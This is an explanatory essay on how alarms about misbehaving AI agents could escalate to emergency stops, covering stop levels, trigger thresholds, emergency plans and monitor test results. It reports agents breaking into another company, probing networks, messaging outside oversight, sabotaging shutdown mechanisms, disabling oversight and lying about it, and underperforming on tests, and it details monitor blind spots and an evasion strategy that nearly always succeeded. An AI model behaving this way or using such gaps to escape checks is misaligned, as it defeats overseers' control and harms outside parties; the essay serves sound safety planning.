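# How AI developers' misbehavior alarms could reach the people able to shut down data centers

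## The path from a developer's alarm to a data center's power supply

An emergency stop for an AI system, which legislators and the press usually call a "kill switch", is any means of halting a model that acts against its instructions, from ending one job to cutting the electricity to a building. Developers and operators share control of these measures. A developer trains and runs the model, and its staff usually learn of misbehavior first. An operator runs the data center or cloud service that houses the machines. Some developers are their own operators, and others rent computing capacity. This arrangement became a practical worry in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI worked out about a week later that its own models had done it.

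### From the alarm to the stop

Suppose that at 2 a.m. a monitor flags a group of agents, which are copies of a model that use software tools to work through a task on their own. They were assigned programming exercises, but they are scanning other machines on the company's network and trying logins. Nothing stops until the alarm reaches a person who holds the decision right (the recognized authority to order this particular stop) or can find someone who does. A person or a program then has to carry out the order, and someone has to check that the agents have stopped. The escalation chain is the ordered list of people and bodies to whom the alarm passes.

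OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face breach describes how its alarms reach staff. The company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and whoever answers can decide to end the experiment. If the teams cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI was also working on software to end evaluations when nobody answers the page.

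Authority over larger stops was less settled. OpenAI said a new protocol would "clarify" who decides whether to isolate systems, impose containment measures or approve a restart, which suggests that staff could not always tell.

Carrying out the stop order has become the fastest step, at least for OpenAI's research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room*, a November 2026 post, describes a central system that halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job carries an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. Once a person or a monitor marks the job as stopped, the software rejects its requests. The delay comes from a cache of earlier permissions. If Control Room itself fails, all requests fail too, so a crash also stops the models. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds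 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* cautions that the 35 seconds begin only when the stop order arrives, and that OpenAI has released neither independent test results nor a count of how often it has used the system.

If everyone met OpenAI's targets, the agents could keep going until about 3 a.m., because the targets allow half an hour for notification, half an hour to rule out a false alarm, and 35 seconds to stop the agents. Whether an hour is too long depends on how early the alarm sounds. According to the timeline in OpenAI's report, on July 11 agents uploaded a file to Hugging Face and 29 minutes later were sharing that company's live credentials with one another. On this schedule, an alarm at the upload would have come too late to prevent that. OpenAI says, in its own reconstruction made with hindsight, that its present monitors would have paged staff more than a day before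 the breach, in which case an hour would have been soon enough.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) makes it a design requirement that detection and intervention together take less time than the AI system needs for any action that matters to safety. If they take longer, something must slow the system or hold back its outputs until the overseers catch up.

Checking that a shutdown is complete can take far longer than the shutdown itself. OpenAI's staff reported by July 23 that they had shut down all work on the family of models behind the breach. On July 29 they shut down another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family that had been receiving little traffic. Stopping an agent also does not recall what it has already sent. In an example from Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*, another system continues processing a payment instruction after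 the agent has halted, while the dashboard shows no activity.

### Three kinds of signal

A monitor is an automated check on a running model's actions, outputs or written reasoning. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that in September 2026, an AI model acting as a monitor caught an OpenAI model in training that had contacted an outside chatbot. The model had used DNS requests, the lookups that turn internet names into addresses. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needs of the monitored jobs, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

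An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do or tends to do. ExploitGym, the test under way during the July breach, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to see the model's full ability. The result is normally a score that researchers study afterwards, so it goes to the people who decide about training and release and seldom prompts an urgent response. But an evaluation also runs agents on real machines, and a monitor can raise an alarm during the test.

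An interpretability tripwire is an alarm triggered by a pattern in a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and producing an answer. For example, researchers might record that activity while a model follows instructions to deceive someone, then train a small classifier to recognize the pattern and trigger an alarm. The alarm could go off even while the model's written reasoning shows no sign of deception. But the engineer on call would have a classifier's score and perhaps no log of agents trying passwords, which makes a costly stop harder to justify to anyone more senior.

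### Four levels of stop

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), arranges the responses to an out-of-control AI on a ladder of six rungs, from monitoring by the developer to disconnection from the electrical grid. The ladder has no separate rung for stopping a single job, which is what an engineer responding to an alarm at 2 a.m. would try first. Adding that rung and combining the voluntary and compelled versions of the same act gives four levels.

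| Stop | Who can usually perform it | What it interrupts | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload stop | The developer's on-call staff or monitoring software | One training run, evaluation or group of agents | Other jobs on the same model; the job's own program code; instructions already sent elsewhere |
| Model stop | The developer | Every use of one model, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) the developer also locks | Other models; copies on machines outside the developer's control |
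| Network isolation | The developer or cloud provider; for a compelled cut, also the colocation operator and internet carriers | Traffic between a cluster and the outside | The machines and the model on them; anything the agents have already set up elsewhere |
| Facility shutdown | The data-center operator; a utility can cut only the grid supply | All computing in a hall or site, including other customers' work | Copies at other sites; after a grid cut, whatever backup power supplies |

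A workload stop disrupts little enough that it can be ordered on suspicion. In OpenAI's version, the job's code keeps running and requesting output, but the model stops responding, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026). Businesses that use agents can have a similar switch. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from the software company MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account.

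A model stop reaches further, but it misses copies of the model on someone else's hardware. It also leaves the harness running, which is the program around the model that gives an agent its memory and tools. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA TODAY that a harness cut off from one company's model can connect to another's and keep going. This applies mostly to agents at large on the internet. A research job inside a developer's own network should be unable to reach another company's model, as long as the network controls work.

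Colgan and colleagues point out that a single missed path is enough to defeat network isolation, and that blocking every path may mean reaching many private companies. Isolation also doesn't stop the computation, so a model cut off from the network can keep working on whatever it can still access.

A facility shutdown is physically simplest at the level of one building. Michael Vermeer of the research organization RAND told USA TODAY that it could be "trivially easy" to cut the power or the internet connection, but he questioned whether anyone would do it. Cutting either one stops everyone's work in the building and exposes the company to claims from its customers. Vermeer argued that it might never be rational for the people responsible to shut a facility down if they face no liability for leaving it running.

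The levels overlap in practice. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) note in *AI Kill Switches* that a network intervention can block one address or many, and a hardware intervention can disconnect a single chip or an entire data center. Responders can also use the levels out of order. On July 20, OpenAI blocked the ExploitGym evaluation and cut the network access of its research workloads, days before it reported that the models' weights were locked. None of the containment steps OpenAI lists for that month involved the power supply.

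*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends different stops for different causes. For accidents, it recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic stops that trip early and reset quickly, modeled on trading halts in financial markets. For a system that deliberately works against its overseers, it recommends escalation, meaning deliberate, authorized measures that stay in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone. The distinction is sensible, but responders may be unable to draw it when the alarm first sounds. Agents that scan a network may be stuck on an impossible exercise or looking for a way out, and the first log entries could well be identical in both cases. That is a reason to make the smallest stop automatic and determine the cause afterwards.

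### Who sees the behavior and who controls the building

If smaller measures fail to stop the misbehavior, the engineer needs a larger one. Developers hold almost all the evidence of misbehavior. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that detection relied on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited checking by outsiders. Staff in the data center's control room monitor electrical load, temperature and the health of equipment. They probably couldn't tell from power use whether agents were attacking a network or doing their exercises, since both likely draw about the same amount.

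Electrical load is a poor warning sign even when the developer itself is alarmed. In August 2026, OpenAI moved Astra, a model it suspected of having critical hacking ability, into more secure environments. Over the following week, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, the allocation of processors to Astra-class models fell 59.2%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed processors, and total use barely changed. An operator monitoring only electrical load would likely not have noticed the shift.

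This split matters less when the developer owns the data center, because one company then controls both the monitor and the circuit breaker. An executive with authority over both can order a shutdown, but the alarm may not reach that executive, or the executive may be unwilling to shut down everything else running in the hall.

A developer that rents data center capacity can end its own jobs, lock its own weights and close many of its own network connections through software without asking anyone, but it cannot shut off power to the building. In a cloud service, the operator owns the machines as well as the building. In a colocation center, the operator supplies space, power and cooling, and the tenant typically brings the servers. In both cases, the developer's engineer has to persuade the operator to cut the power based on evidence that the operator's staff cannot see, and the operator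 may have other customers in the same hall. OpenAI was in roughly this position in July because, according to its report, the affected research systems were partly in a public cloud.

Colgan and colleagues describe a harder case. A developer licenses a model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in leased colocation space. The agent breaks into a few hundred organizations and feeds the firm false logs. The developer has no control over the adapted agent or its hardware, the firm's own monitoring shows nothing wrong, and the landlord sees a legitimate paying tenant. Nobody raises the alarm, because nobody in a position to monitor the agent has an accurate picture of its behavior. Such an agent also doesn't need a giant site, because running a model takes far less computing than training it. The sites that could host one are therefore smaller, more numerous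 and harder to spot.

### Three questions for the evidence

Whether an alarm could end in a timely stop comes down to three things that can each fail separately.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team noticed in late May that agents were leaving one another messages on a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. If a warning did not get through to leaders within one company in more than five weeks, there is little reason to expect one to pass easily to a data center's landlord or utility.

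An alarm needs to reach someone with the authority to act on it. Somani and colleagues found in 2025 that developers' safety frameworks had no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is such a threshold, but it covers pausing "the relevant activity", not shutting down a data center.

According to Feldgoise and colleagues, whoever orders a stop must know where the incident comes from, the least disruptive way to halt it, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to verify the result. Software now supplies most of this information in advance for a research job at OpenAI, but for a rented hall, someone may have to start gathering it by telephone in the middle of the night, which could delay the stop until it is too late.

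## Deciding in advance when an alarm should stop a system

An engineer responding to an alarm at 2 a.m. has to judge how likely it is to be true, how much harm a stop would do, and whether there is time to ask anyone. A company can settle much of this beforehand by agreeing on triggers, which are conditions that require a specified response. A more sensitive trigger stops more real incidents but also causes more stops over false alarms.

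### How likely an alarm has to be

Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is true and *C* the cost of a needless stop. Let *L* be the loss that a stop would avert if the alarm is true, after subtracting what the stop itself costs. Compared with always making the right call, letting the system run costs *pL* on average, because the loss occurs only if the alarm is true. Stopping it costs (1 − *p*)*C* on average, because the stop is needless only if the alarm is false. Stopping is the cheaper choice when

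*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*

and collecting the terms in *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

This is ordinary expected-cost reasoning. An alarm that is very probably false can still justify a stop if the stop costs far less than the loss. The table applies this to invented figures, with *L* held at $200 million for every level of stop.

| Stop | Cost of a needless stop (invented) | Stop if the probability exceeds |
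|---|---|---|
| Workload stop | $2 million | about 1% |
| Model stop | $20 million | about 9% |
| Network isolation | $50 million | 20% |
| Facility shutdown | $200 million | 50% |

At the 1% threshold, a company would order about 99 needless workload stops for each necessary one. The needless stops would cost $198 million and the necessary one would avert $200 million in losses, so the company would roughly break even. Facility shutdowns would break even at one needless shutdown for each necessary one.

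So each level of stop should have its own trigger. If a company used the 50% threshold for every level, its engineers would leave agents running despite a 30% chance of a serious attack, even though stopping them would cost $2 million. Using the 1% threshold for every level would lead them to cut power to data halls on alarms that are false 98 times in 100.

The value of a facility shutdown is the harm it prevents beyond what a smaller stop would have prevented. Suppose a workload stop ends nine real incidents in ten. Shutting down the hall straight away then averts only an extra $20 million on average, and its threshold rises from 50% to about 91%. If the workload stop visibly fails, the full $200 million is at stake again and the threshold returns to 50%. The failure is also evidence that the alarm is real, because it is hard to explain away an agent that keeps acting after someone has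 ended its job. A sensible trigger for cutting power would therefore usually include the failure of a smaller stop.

The rule's weak point is that nobody knows *L*. Raising *L* from $200 million to $20 billion lowers the threshold for the facility shutdown from 50% to about 1%. Two people who read the logs identically can therefore disagree about cutting the power because they disagree about how bad an AI incident could get. It is much easier to have that argument in advance than during an incident.

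The answer also depends on whose losses count. An operator that would bear the whole $200 million cost of a shutdown, but only a quarter of the loss from the incident, would wait until the alarm was 80% likely to be true. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an incident-response framework from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists what a developer risks by withdrawing a model: broken customer applications, lost revenue, legal claims if its contracts did not reserve the right to withdraw it, and rivals that keep operating. Most of the harm from a runaway system might fall on people outside the company, so a company that considers only its own losses will probably set the trigger too high for everyone else.

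Planning can also lower the threshold by reducing *C*. O'Brien and colleagues propose that customers in safety-critical work, such as emergency services, keep an older model, ordinary software or human staff ready as a fallback. They also want contracts to permit emergency withdrawals and to excuse the developer from its uptime guarantees when one happens. Gruetzemacher makes the same argument on a national scale, saying that leaders will be more willing to authorize a large shutdown if they know that food, medicine and power supplies can withstand it. In the invented example, preparations that cut the cost of a facility shutdown from $200 million to $50 million would lower its threshold from 50% to 20%.

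### How long responders have

An alarm can clear its threshold and still come too late. Counting from the moment the misbehavior begins, a stop is timely only if

detection + notification + decision + execution < time until the harm becomes irreversible.

O'Brien and colleagues recall that a trading software failure cost Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour in 2012. OpenAI's response targets allow about an hour between an alarm and a stop, so a stop on that schedule would have come after Knight had already lost the money.

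Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a more general gap between what AI systems can do and what institutions can do to control them. They concede that neither quantity has an agreed unit, and that a widening gap may still leave a safe margin. For a single alarm, the margin is the number of minutes until irreversible harm minus the number of minutes needed to respond. It shrinks as models work faster, even if responders do not slow down.

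How long people can take to decide whether to stop a system depends on what happens if nobody decides. Under *continue by default*, the system runs until someone orders a stop. Under *pause by default*, activity stops unless responders show within a set time that the alarm is false. Under *automatic stop*, software ends the activity when the alarm sounds, without waiting for a decision, and people investigate afterwards.

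In a hypothetical case, detecting the misbehavior takes five minutes, notifying someone takes ten, and carrying out the stop takes one. An automatic stop takes six minutes because it doesn't wait for a person to respond. Pause by default, with a half-hour limit on the decision, takes at most 46 minutes. Continue by default takes 16 minutes plus the time to decide, so if the person on call sleeps through the page for three hours, the agents keep running for more than three hours. Pause by default is fast enough for harm that becomes irreversible after an hour, but if the harm becomes irreversible after 20 minutes, responders can rely only on the automatic stop.

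Pausing by default works only if the pause doesn't depend on someone being awake. If a person has to order it when the limit expires, the agents keep running if nobody answers the page. So the software OpenAI was building to end evaluations after an unanswered page matters as much as the 30-minute limit.

There is a puzzle about waiting at all. If an alarm already clears the 1% threshold, the rule favors stopping at once. Waiting pays only when a check is likely to prevent a needless stop and little can go wrong in the meantime. Let *q* be the chance that, if the alarm is true, the harm becomes irreversible during the wait, and assume the check always gives the right answer. Waiting is then the cheaper choice when

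*q* < (1 − *p*)*C* / (*pL*)

With the invented costs and a 5% chance that the alarm is true, responders should delay a workload stop only if *q* is below 19%. If the alarm is 60% likely to be true and calls for a facility shutdown, they can check first unless *q* exceeds about 67%. So small stops should be automatic or nearly so, while large ones can usually wait for a check, as long as the check has a deadline.

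*Deployment corrections* describes a fictional incident in which hours pass before a shutdown. From 1 a.m., about 15% of a public model's answers are unrelated to what customers asked, because one copy of the model is hijacking others to work on an antiviral drug. Software cuts off everyone except essential customers if 3% of responses draw complaints, but people see only one in ten of the bad answers because programs consume the rest. If the limit applies to all responses, complaints could reach at most 1.5% in the first hour and would hit 3% only when the share of bad answers had doubled, around 3 a.m. The security team finishes its analysis by 5 a.m. and concludes that someone has hacked the system. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team's leader consults the playbook and orders a full shutdown on their own authority.

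The playbook saved the time it would have taken to wake the chief executive, but it didn't shorten the hours spent on detection and diagnosis, during which the essential customers kept receiving corrupted answers. A lower complaint limit, or a monitor that could read the answers no human saw, would have saved more time than a faster escalation chain.

### Perez's four dimensions of stopping

A threshold defines what evidence is enough to stop a system, but the on-call engineer may have that evidence and still be unable to stop it. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) argues that a means of stopping is a legal and institutional practice as well as a device, and analyzes it along four dimensions.

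- *Technical affordances* are what responders can interrupt, at what point, how quickly, and with what side effects.
- *Interruption authority* is who may stop what, under which conditions, and over whose objection.
- *Epistemic triggers* are the evidence that justifies a stop.
- *Epistemic standing* is whose knowledge counts when people start, confirm or contest a stop.

All four dimensions are easy with an escalator. It has a red button, anyone present may press it, the danger is visible, and recognizing it takes no expertise. All four get harder in a rented data hall. The operator's night manager may lack permission to cut the power on a tenant's word, and only the developer's engineer can interpret the log that would justify doing so. A plan that sets a trigger but doesn't settle whether the operator will accept the engineer's account omits the dimension where this call is most likely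 to fail.

Perez lists six places where responders can interrupt a system: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors, and the power supply. Different companies usually control them, and halting one can leave the activity running at another. Cutting the power may corrupt the logs that investigators need afterwards, which is easy to forget in an emergency and should be included in *C*. Corrupted logs also make it harder to establish whether the alarm was true, and so to set the threshold better next time.

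Perez's evidence that authority and capability fail separately comes from about 1,400 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI harms. Two language models from rival developers coded the reports independently. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible but didn't happen, cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring mostly lacked the legal authority to act, while those involving vehicles, robots and autonomous agents mostly lacked the technical means. The percentages deserve some caution because language models did the coding and the database holds only what people reported. The split still makes sense, since legal authority and technical means each achieve little without the other.

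Agents can also make the evidence unreliable. Perez points to experiments in which models disabled their oversight and denied doing so, or deliberately failed tests of their abilities. A monitor may therefore raise no alarm because nothing is wrong, or because the system has learned what the monitor looks for. Responders who estimate *p* from alarms alone will then underestimate it, especially for the systems that are best at hiding misbehavior.

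### What the emergency plans propose

Several groups have published plans for AI emergencies, and most of them say more about preparing for a stop than about who performs it.

O'Brien and colleagues give the most detailed account of triggers and roles. They propose that a developer first work out how a model could cause a catastrophe, then set a threshold for each route and an action to take when it is reached. In their example, the threshold is clear evidence that someone is using the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. Once that threshold is reached, the developer calls an emergency meeting, keeps access open for safety-critical customers, and moves everyone else to an older model until it has fixed the problem. Possible responses range from blocking one user to "powering off", which means disconnecting the relevant part of the data center.

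O'Brien and colleagues also call for a written document that sets out who makes which decisions, including who takes over when senior people are unavailable. They decline to recommend how companies should divide the authority, but they describe the options. One is the Andon cord, which lets any worker on Toyota's production line pause it. Amazon adapted the idea so that customer-support staff can pull a defective product from sale. O'Brien and colleagues also want staff drills to cover likely events, severe events, and behavior that nobody has yet identified.

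The framework also gives the operator a substantial role. Cloud companies and developers should share a playbook that sets out what each can see, what each can switch off, when each must inform the other, and how they decide. Someone with that playbook could skip many of the phone calls. But the framework covers models that customers already use through a developer's interface. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal evaluation, where the "customer" was OpenAI's own research staff, so a company that fully followed the framework could still have had no plan for what happened in July.

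RAND's 2025 report by Somani and colleagues recommends that developers write escalation protocols, hold regular exercises to make sure they work, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. It also recommends that governments provide disclosure channels and protection for whistleblowers. These steps by governments could help when a warning stalls inside a company for weeks, as the one about OpenAI's agents and their message board did, but they would be far too slow for an attack in progress. RAND's published summary addresses its recommendations to developers, governments, AI safety institutes and researchers, and includes no separate task for data-center operators.

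The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. It tracks seven indicators, among them deception, self-preservation and the unauthorized acquisition of resources, and combines them into five warning levels above a Level 0 of normal operation:

| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 1 | Signs in research or controlled tests only |
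| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Repeated incidents with a consistent pattern across different uses |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, or measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective, and harm at scale |

These levels describe how worried a government or an industry should be over months, so they are a poor guide to a single alarm. The July breach, for example, began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, but did measurable harm to another company, which is a mark of Level 4. Level 5 would be useless as a trigger for a stop, because by definition the stops have largely ceased to work by then. A company could still use the scale to adjust its triggers. If the industry moved from Level 2 to Level 3, an ambiguous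 alarm would be more likely to be true, so the company could reasonably act on weaker evidence.

The Institute for Security and Technology is also the group that reports having run tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated incident. It held two to test its suspicion that policymakers knew little about loss of control, and they confirmed a gap in knowledge and perception. That finding is useful, but it doesn't show how long an alarm takes to reach a circuit breaker.

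Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. Within each class, the measures for accidents differ from those for systems that actively resist control.

- *Class 0* covers local measures, such as isolating a system or tripping an automatic kill switch, up to and including the disruption of a single data center.
- *Class 1* covers the shutdown of computing clusters or whole cloud regions, the disruption of networks, and the disabling of robots.
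- *Class 2* covers emergency shutdowns of critical infrastructure such as power and industrial production, with harm likely to reach billions of people.

All four levels, from workload stop to facility shutdown, fit inside Class 0, where Gruetzemacher assumes that developers can end the incident without outside help. A developer that rents its data hall does need outside help, so the hard part of its escalation chain falls within a class that the framework treats as easy.

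Higher up, he requires authorization at progressively higher levels of government, and for Class 2 he asks for extremely high confidence that the threat is real. This is hard to reconcile with the threshold rule. If Class 2 measures are meant to prevent the permanent loss of human control, *L* is larger than even a catastrophic *C*, perhaps many times larger, and the threshold should be low. The better argument for demanding high confidence is that nobody could estimate *p* reliably in such a crisis, and that the shutdown would do enormous, irreversible harm. Gruetzemacher concedes that high confidence may be impossible to reach quickly. He suggests that protocols may be needed to let a shutdown go ahead if responders can't reach the people in charge of the infrastructure. That would be pause by default on the largest possible scale, and it would need much better evidence than any monitor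 now provides.

His framework leaves out detection and verification, and starts once somebody has established that the alarm is true. It is based on hypothetical scenarios, and the 5 a.m. shutdown described by O'Brien and colleagues is also hypothetical.

China already has an emergency system that could cover AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes its four phases: prevention, monitoring, emergency response and rebuilding. In September 2025, the country's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and recommend automated real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

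Zhang and colleagues propose that Chinese regulators require frontier safety policies, in which developers commit to particular safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. They place these policies in the prevention and monitoring phases, and say their interest is in the equivalent of fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. A stop order is a fire escape in this comparison, so the proposal does little for an alarm that is already sounding. The same is true of the "yellow lines" and "red lines" in a voluntary framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on a model's development or release, but the evidence of a crossing is an evaluation result that people discuss over days or weeks. The duties in these policies fall on developers, and the case for them comes from comparing regulations,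 without any trial of a response.

The plans give developers a reasonable template for the first half of the escalation chain. The second half, from the developer to the data center, depends largely on O'Brien and colleagues' proposal for a shared playbook. None of the plans reports a timed test of a stop from alarm to shutdown. The easiest improvement would be for a developer and its landlord to rehearse and time one telephone call at night.

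### Objections to agreeing on triggers beforehand

Attackers have reason to target a channel that can shut down a data center. In 2017, investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. According to Perez, its makers had built it to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state, and it was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down. An attacker can also impersonate someone with authority. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

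The usual safeguards are to authenticate whoever orders a shutdown and to put the controls where the agent can't reach them. Tests by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Perez cites, support the second safeguard. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Perez notes that such tests are stylized and that models often suspect they are being tested. Still, if a stop relies on the agent's cooperation, the agent may obey an impostor or resist its owner.

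Gruetzemacher adds that a compromised circuit breaker should fail toward disconnection. That is right for containing a dangerous system, but it also lets anyone cause an outage by damaging the breaker. In the invented example, a forced workload stop costs the company $2 million and interrupts some research, while a forced facility shutdown costs it $200 million and may cut off customers who had nothing to do with the alarm. The risk of deliberate outages is therefore a weak objection to automatic workload stops but a strong one to any arrangement in which one message can cut a building's power. Before cutting a building's power, the operator should at least call the developer back on a number agreed on beforehand. The call adds a few minutes, which the time condition will usually allow for a stop of that size.

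Needless stops may also teach people to ignore alarms. Security staff call this alert fatigue, and O'Brien and colleagues treat it as a serious risk. They propose grading both the alerts and the responses. Staff could easily dismiss mild alerts, while "code red" alerts would signal emergencies. The threshold would be low for gentle measures such as filtering outputs and high for shutdown. They also want companies to log false alarms and use them to recalibrate the monitors.

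The objection barely changes the calculation for workload stops. If each needless stop did another $1 million of damage by making staff less attentive, the threshold would rise from about 1% to about 1.5%. But this calculation leaves out the risk that attention collapses all at once. An engineer who has seen 99 false alarms in a row may well dismiss the next one without reading it, even though it could be real. Automating the smallest stops helps because they no longer depend on the engineer's attention. However, someone who has approved 99 harmless restarts is likely to approve the hundredth in a few seconds, so a company that automates its stops should focus its scrutiny on restarts. Whether staff can cope with the false alarms depends on how often real monitors produce them, which has to be measured. Requiring several alarms to agree before a large stop would also reduce the number of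 needless ones.

The strongest objection is that people can write triggers only for behavior they have imagined. OpenAI seems to have had no trigger for agents leaving one another messages. Perez gives the example of an ordinary assistant that drifts beyond its task one reasonable step at a time, so no single step would justify a stop.

One partial solution is to base triggers on what the agent is permitted to do. A trigger such as "contacts any machine outside its assigned list" covers tricks that nobody has thought of, while "attempts to log in with a stolen password" covers only one. Triggers can also add up small departures over time. Perez cites an experiment by Aditya Dhodapkar and Farhaan Pishori in which a simple monitor flagged most violations three to four steps before they happened. Permission-based triggers still depend on someone listing the permissions correctly, and they will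 not fire if a system does harm entirely within its permissions.

For the remaining cases, O'Brien and colleagues want staff to be able to order a stop even when no threshold has been crossed. This is sound advice, and companies should treat fixed triggers as a minimum. But people who can stop something often fail to do so. Pilots are required to abandon an unstable landing approach and go around, yet Perez reports that only about 3% of unstable approaches end that way. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

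The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the emergency buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person that July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. This is some evidence for drills, since riders had the button and were allowed to press it both times. But it is only one case, and a button anyone may press is far simpler than a call to a data center at night.

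## How reliable monitors, evaluations and interpretability checks are as triggers

Under the threshold rule, an engineer stops a system when the alarm is likely enough to be true. Estimating that likelihood requires three numbers: the share of misbehavior a check catches, the share of harmless activity it flags by mistake (the false-alarm rate), and how common the misbehavior is. The delay between the act and the alarm also matters. Published tests mostly measure the share of misbehavior caught.

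### What tests of monitors have found

Anthropic uses one of its Claude models to monitor others at work inside the company. In February 2026, the monitor checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands that the company's coding agent produced for more than 90% of employees. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes two newer monitors. One reads only the agent's output and written reasoning, and the other also reads the instructions and earlier steps. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to get past the April system.

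| Monitor | Test material | Cases | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Simulated subtle attacks | 187 | 91% |
| February 2026 | Simple simulated attacks from the UK government's AI Security Institute | 37 | 100% |
| February 2026 | Simulated attacks from other outside researchers | 46 | 98% |
| February 2026 | Real work records that staff edited to include an attack | 5 | 5 |
| April 2026 | Invented written reasoning about high-stakes misconduct | not stated | 72% |
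| April 2026 | Hidden side tasks that Mythos Preview completed | 69 | 93% |
| April 2026 | Attacks that staff staged in an internal exercise | 5 | 5 |
| April 2026 | Real records of reckless or insecure behavior | 7 | 5 |
| April 2026 | METR tester's attack strategies of moderate effort | 10 | 7.5 |
| April 2026 | METR tester's best strategy | 1 | about 0% |

The monitors caught most of the simulated attacks, but METR's tester found a strategy that got past them almost every time. Anthropic concedes that a model that knew certain strategies could escape nearly all detection. The seven real records matter most to an engineer judging an alarm during ordinary work, but they are too few to estimate the catch rate precisely. The monitors caught five of the seven, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between roughly 30% and 96%.

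A flag also doesn't necessarily reach a person. The February monitor raised about 10,000 flags a week. Software filtered and summarized them, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. Anthropic had tested the monitor but not the filter. It acknowledged the same month that it also hadn't tested how well its follow-up investigations would expose a misaligned model.

In April, the monitors flagged between 1% and 1.2% of the internal traffic they checked. Some of those flags were right, but nearly all of the traffic was presumably harmless, so the false-alarm rate is probably close to the flagged share and can't be much above it. A second stage then discarded 95% of the flags from the monitor that reads instructions as well as output. In a simple test, staff mixed five staged attacks into a day's traffic, and the second stage kept four. In real use, Mythos Preview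 twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the second stage discarded them, probably because its designers had tuned it for other dangers.

None of these results accounts for delay. The monitors check records after the agent has acted, and by April researchers were reading about 50 records a week, a reasonable pace for an investigation but far too slow for an emergency. When monitoring misses something, the delay can be much longer. An early version of Opus 4.6 caused a security incident in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August, and only because its staff were assembling records to share with METR.

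### Activity that nobody monitors

A monitor can't catch misbehavior in activity it doesn't check. A commentary on the company's next risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that the fuller monitor checked 25% of consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models used tools. According to the commentary, all the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

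Suppose a run has 100 steps and the monitor samples each one independently at 0.2%. It has about an 18% chance of checking at least one step, so even a perfect monitor would catch fewer than one such run in five. At 25%, it would check at least one step in almost every run. The catch rates in the table apply only to what the monitor checks.

The same commentary describes an employee's agents that ran outside the monitoring on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Staff learned about the agents after one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a related failure, in which filters meant to stop people misusing models for biological weapons were off for contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the log of what they would have flagged, so the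 lack of alerts during those eleven months was not evidence that there was no misuse, and apparently nobody knew this.

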